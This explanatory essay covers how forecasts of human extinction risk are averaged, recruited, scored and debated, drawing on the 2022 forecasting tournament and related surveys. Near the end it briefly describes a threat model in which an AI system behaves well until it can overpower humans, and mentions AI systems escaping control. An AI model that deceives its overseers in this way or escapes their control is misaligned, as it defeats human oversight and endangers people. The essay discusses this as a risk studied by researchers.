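A mean depends heavily on the most worried forecasters, and a geometric mean can depend heavily on the least worried. A median gives nobody extra influence for holding an extreme view, but it would be the same if Jonas had answered 0.3% instead of 10%. For someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right and has no other information, the mean is the correct probability to use. This is a good argument for the mean when the answers are sincere and considered, but a bad one when a few people have typed 50% without much thought.

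The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, and there is some evidence that this works on questions with known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute found that taking the median of participants' shorter-run forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual performance. A standard deviation measures how much the individuals varied, so this is a substantial gain. This result shows that a median beats most individuals on short-run questions, but it is weak evidence that a median beats a mean on extinction.

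Grilo calculated all three averages from the tournament's data, combining the answers of superforecasters and experts. The table gives the yearly chance of extinction in units of 1 in 100 million and leaves out answers of exactly zero. One forecaster in twenty answered below the "lowest 5%" value, and one in twenty answered above the "highest 5%" value.

| Yearly chance of extinction, per 100 million | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes except disease |
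|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Geometric mean | 5,480 | 937 | 47 |
| Median | 12,900 | 1,280 | 64 |
| Mean | 120,000 | 20,800 | 8,400 |
| Highest 5% | 593,000 | 51,700 | 12,900 |

AI has the highest probability of causing extinction on all three averages, ten times that of nuclear war by the median and about six times by each of the other two. This agreement makes the tournament's ranking of AI above nuclear war much more convincing than a single median could, at least as a summary of what these participants believed.

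The order reverses among the lowest answers, where nuclear war is rated seven times as likely as AI to cause extinction. People who doubted that AI would cause extinction tended to give it a lower probability than those who doubted nuclear extinction gave to nuclear war, perhaps because nuclear weapons already exist. Grilo thought the reversal interesting but probably unimportant. It affects only estimates so low that neither danger would deserve much attention.

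The choice of average changed the AI estimate by a factor of 22, while the highest 5% and lowest 5% of forecasts differed by a factor of about 489,000. Working out which forecasters to believe therefore matters much more for judging how dangerous AI is than choosing the best average. We can't tell from Grilo's comparison whether AI's lead over microbes also holds under a different average, because the main tournament didn't include the questions about pathogens.

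A median can also look more certain than it is. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper limit only about twice the lower one. Another reader explained that the interval describes what the middle forecaster would say. If sixty of a hundred people answer 1%, researchers can be nearly sure that the median is 1%, even if the other answers range from one in a billion to 90%. Answers often cluster in this way. A narrow interval therefore means that researchers know the median opinion precisely, even if that opinion is badly wrong.

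### Answers of exactly zero

Some participants in the 2022 tournament said that extinction had no chance at all of happening. Grilo counted these answers:

| Extinction by 2100 | Answers | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 (3.2%) | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 (4.3%) | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 (6.2%) | 8 |
| Natural causes except disease | 159 | 9 (5.7%) | 6 |

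Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros, which is surprising for people known for careful work with probabilities. Taken literally, a zero means no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind, because updating a probability means multiplying it by something, and zero times anything is zero. Grilo considered such answers unreasonable, but supposed the forecasters meant an extremely small chance.

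The zeros make almost no difference to a median, which is one practical reason to use it. They lower a mean by a few per cent. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, so Grilo left the zeros out. The remaining answers therefore overstate the full group's concern, and they do so unevenly, because more people gave zero for nuclear war than for AI.

Replacing the zeros with a very small number keeps the people who gave those answers in the calculation, but someone has to choose the number. If every zero became 1 in 100 billion over the 78 years, the geometric mean for AI would fall by more than half and the mean for nuclear war by about two-thirds. The AI mean would then be nearly eight times the nuclear war mean, up from about six times.

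An earlier analysis of forecasts about world events used a much larger replacement for zeros. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which covered 44 superforecasters and 123 events, changed every zero to 0.001, or 0.1%.

Replacing answers of zero with 0.1% before taking a geometric mean does little harm when the question is about an election or a ceasefire. It would seriously distort estimates of extinction risk, because 0.1% is higher than the superforecasters' median for nuclear war (0.074%) and ten times their median for engineered pathogens. The ten people who thought nuclear war had no chance of ending humanity would slightly raise the geometric mean.

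## Whose estimates deserve weight?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed by far more than any choice of average could explain, so anyone who wants to use their numbers has to decide whom to believe. The superforecasters gave extinction by AI before 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the AI experts gave it 3%. Waiting to see what happens would hardly help, because both groups thought survival very likely. If AI has not ended humanity by 2101, someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Any reason for trusting one group over another has to come from other evidence, such as its record on smaller questions or how researchers chose its members.

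### The order depends on the group

Scholars who study human extinction tend to put AI first and engineered microbes not far behind, as Ord did. Environmental scientists and the general public give quite different lists.

Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, ran the survey of 222 scientists that raised the possibility of global systemic collapse. It asked them about 30 global risks in autumn 2019 and published the results in its *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2020* (2020). The scientists ranked extreme weather first for both likelihood and impact, with climate change, biodiversity loss and water crises in the next three places on both lists. They ranked most technological risks much lower.

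The scientists may not disagree with the tournament's forecasters. Future Earth asked about the next ten years, and a drought can do severe damage in several countries without threatening the species. The superforecasters also expected very little danger from AI before 2030. Most of the scientists study changes in the climate, ecosystems and societies, so they were judging their own subject, just as the AI experts were.

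Recent events can also change how experts rank risks. Infectious disease was in neither of Future Earth's top tens in 2019, a few months before Covid-19 began to spread. *Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk by Both Scientists* (Wynes, 2022) compared a later round of the survey with one of business and political leaders, and found that both groups ranked infectious disease higher than in earlier years. Covid-19 was evidence about pandemics, but scientists had known for decades that one was likely, so part of the rise probably came from respondents having just lived through one.

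The public's ranking also depends on how pollsters ask. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. The polling company YouGov had asked a similar question in 2023, but let people choose up to three answers from a list.

| Cause | Unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
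|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly twice as many people chose AI from a list in 2023 as named it without one in 2024. The list's effect was larger than that, because most people in 2024 named three causes, while those in 2023 seem to have chosen about two. AI therefore made up roughly 8% of all answers in 2023 and 3% in 2024. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may think of it themselves but worry about looking silly.

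The 2024 poll is little help in judging where engineered microbes rank. Elsey and Moss had a separate category for man-made pandemics, but used it only when people said that the disease would come from an experiment or an attack. They counted answers that said only "a virus" in the 37%, whatever kind the person had in mind.

Both polls measured how many people named each cause, not how likely they thought it was. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elsey and Moss work, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, five times the figure from the tournament's AI experts. Yet only about 7% of Americans named AI when another organisation asked them to list likely causes of extinction. The public can therefore seem much more or much less worried about AI than the specialists, depending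 on which poll a writer quotes.

### How researchers found their experts

Experts who don't take extinction risk seriously are unlikely to spend four months in a tournament about it. The tournament's organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and 44% of their experts said they had spent more than 200 hours on such work in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

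The effect was probably greatest for microbes, where the sample was smallest. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the tournament, six specialised in health security, and only one was a synthetic biologist and one a bioengineer, according to Williams. The organisers admitted that they did not know what a representative sample of biorisk experts would look like, since the label covers so many professions.

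AI Impacts avoided some of this problem by inviting thousands of published AI researchers, although only about a tenth replied to its latest survey. No survey of biologists on a similar scale appears to have asked about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited more widely for its 2025 study of AI and epidemics, including professors from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories as well as people from biosecurity think tanks. But the study had only 46 experts, and they forecast epidemics rather than extinction.

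A larger survey might not produce considered answers either. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report that when the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea at first. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and then had them consider what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one expert still called it impossible, and the others agreed reasonably well on its likelihood.

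The experts may have given their first answers without ever having considered the question, in which case a quick poll of biologists would underestimate the risk. Or a persistent interviewer may have talked them into taking a remote danger too seriously. The experts refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared for their reputations, so at least some biologists may be more worried than they will say in public.

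Dropouts made the tournament's groups even more selective. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more willing to accept arguments for extinction risk. Nobody has tested this, but a personality questionnaire would make it easy to test.

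Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions about the near future, where dramatic events usually don't happen and forecasters do well by expecting little change. That habit may mislead them about a technology with no precedent. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when they had to forecast more than 12 months ahead.

### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

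By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The college graduates the institute had surveyed separately did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The scores are a reason to give the public's probabilities less weight, but not to favor either experts or superforecasters over the other.

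Nobody forecast especially well. On average, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but no better than the trend rule.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
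|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave all four results a higher probability. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they are counted as one, the experts' average of 24.6%, against 9.7%, favours them by only about 2.5 to 1.

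The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. Experts in both fields had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

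The institute also divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. It found no significant correlation between accuracy and the estimates for any of the risks. This weakens one argument for the lower figures on AI, which is that they came from the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The participants who were best at predicting real events have not so far given significantly lower figures.

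The missing correlation may be due as much to the questions as to the forecasters. Karger and colleagues warned in March 2022, before the tournament began, that good short-run indicators of existential risk are hard to find. The organisers later acknowledged that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. Results on those questions can't show which group is right about extinction.

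### Faster AI progress and the chance of extinction

The tournament's next questions can't be scored until 2030, so the institute has no new scores for 2026. Other evidence from this year, such as AI's progress on research tasks and the earlier dates in the latest AI Impacts survey, suggests that the 2022 forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

But forecasters have overestimated AI's practical effects. They expected about five times as many beginners with AI to succeed in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial as actually did. The trial is a closer guide to extinction risk than a mathematics contest, because a danger has to work outside the computer to kill people.

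In the tournament's follow-up survey, the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. It was still six times as high when both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. So even if the experts turned out to be right about when AGI will arrive, most of the disagreement would remain, because it concerns what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

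Faster progress might also change the danger itself, because it leaves less time to make powerful systems safe but could give people better tools for defending themselves.

The superforecasters' mistake about speed should still make them less confident in the rest of their thinking about AI. For somebody at 0.38%, being less confident will usually mean raising the estimate, because there is so little room to lower it. That justifies moving towards 1% or so, but it is far from enough to justify adopting the experts' number.

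### Why four months of argument changed so little

People who weigh evidence carefully should change their estimates when they hear a good argument they had not considered. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and hears an argument that is three times as likely to hold up if the danger is real as if it is not. Their estimate should rise to about 0.3%. A worried forecaster at 10% who hears an equally good argument on the other side should fall to about 3.6%. The forecaster's estimate would then be about 12 times the sceptic's, down from 100 times.

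Nothing like this happened in the tournament, although the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues blame confirmation bias, partly because the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

That pattern has a more innocent explanation. Anyone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable will give low figures for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The superforecasters' estimates were also much higher for 2100 than for 2030. The other evidence, that worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only one side of the argument.

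Several participants offered more ordinary reasons when they discussed the results online. By the time the experts and superforecasters met, they were tired after months of work, and posting on the forum was optional at that stage. One participant thought strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and wished participants could have called one another.

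If these participants are right, the format explains the failure to converge better than the arguments do. But in the institute's later study, 22 people spent many hours on the question, and the worried and sceptical groups still ended up far apart. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from assumptions people already held, such as how readily to accept a long argument about something nobody has seen.

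The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published two anonymous evaluations of the study in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used an AI model to compare the original report with the journal version. According to the model's comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the team had not acted on several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal warned that the model or the evaluators might have been wrong.

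### Grading the methods

A group's estimate also depends on the method behind it. Beard and colleagues reviewed more than sixty published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of disaster and graded the methods informally. These are their grades for seven of the ten:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models that extend past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
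| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion polls | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous microbe could escape through an accident (1%) or an attack (2%). The chance of a release is then about 3%. If containment fails half the time, the chance of a wide outbreak is about 1.5%. Engineers use fault trees because they show where a safeguard would do most good, but the arithmetic is wrong if one event affects several branches. A war, for example, could make an attack more likely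 and also ruin containment. A Bayesian network can include such links, but somebody has to supply a probability for each one, and nobody had used one to study existential risk when Beard and colleagues wrote.

In the Delphi method, a form of structured elicitation that RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. People with extreme views have to defend them, but some experts may move towards the group just to avoid standing out.

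Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Researchers on disease can count past influenza pandemics, laboratory infections and biological attacks, which have occurred at many different scales, and use the smaller events to estimate how often a much larger one might occur. Researchers on AI have no comparable record of deaths to extrapolate from.

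Researchers who have data can still disagree. Two analyses of laboratory research on altered influenza, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier, used the same simple model but reached probabilities more than ten million times apart. That gap is wider than the one between the highest and lowest 5% of the tournament's forecasts for extinction by AI. With a model, though, readers can find the inputs responsible for the gap. For example, Fouchier argued that old accident records overstate the danger because laboratory safety has generally improved, and other researchers can check that claim. They have no equivalent way to check why one person feels that the risk from AI is 3% and another feels that it is 0.3%.

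Beard and colleagues specifically called for more structured work on AI, and the 2022 tournament provided it two years later. But the tournament's separate questions about extinction by pathogens amounted to an opinion poll. By these grades, its estimate for AI came from a better method than its estimate for engineered microbes.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* is Baum's reply to the review. He noticed that the methods with the best results tended to be the hardest to use, as the table shows. He also questioned whether researchers always need a number. A measure that reduces a danger and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the probability, and officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

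Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that good methods are usually harder, but thought that the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible. In their original review, they suggested that authors could explain their reasoning and say how uncertain they are with almost no extra effort. They thought many authors do neither, partly because admitting doubt makes them seem less credible. They also noted that as little as an hour of training in probability noticeably improves people's forecasts.

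Baum's argument about decisions works best for cheap, harmless precautions. It is less persuasive when money for AI safety would otherwise go to disease surveillance, because the relative size of the two dangers then matters. But the funder may need only a rough ratio, and polled experts are more likely to be right about that than about the absolute risk.

### What would shift the weight

One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%. Sceptics can lose a lot of credibility on a question like this but gain very little. Both groups also expect about two international health emergencies with at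 least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so that question can hardly show which group forecasts better.

The most useful new evidence on microbes would be a large survey of working biologists, sampled from publication records, that asked about extinction by 2100 in the tournament's wording. A median close to the superforecasters' 0.01% would suggest that the 1% from seven biorisk experts reflected how they were recruited, while a median close to 1% would mean the superforecasters' figure needed a much better defence than it has had. Asking the same biologists about AI would show whether people outside the field of extinction research rank the two risks in the same order. The tournament's organisers could also let a small, vetted group debate the pathogen questions in private, which would reduce the danger of giving ideas to terrorists.

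Before then, events could change how much weight each side's estimates deserve. Sceptics doubt that an AI system could survive without human workers, so a system that ran and repaired its own power supply and computers for months would be strong evidence against them. A decade in which very capable systems caused no serious harm would support the sceptics, but only partly, because worried researchers expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough to overpower humans.

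Near misses may be the best source of new data. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, argues that analysts of rare disasters should count the times one almost happened. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once in 250 years, a century of records will probably contain no impacts but may contain several close passes. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an early near miss for AI. If companies reported every such incident, researchers could begin to estimate how often AI systems escape control and how far they get, much as they already do for laboratory leaks.
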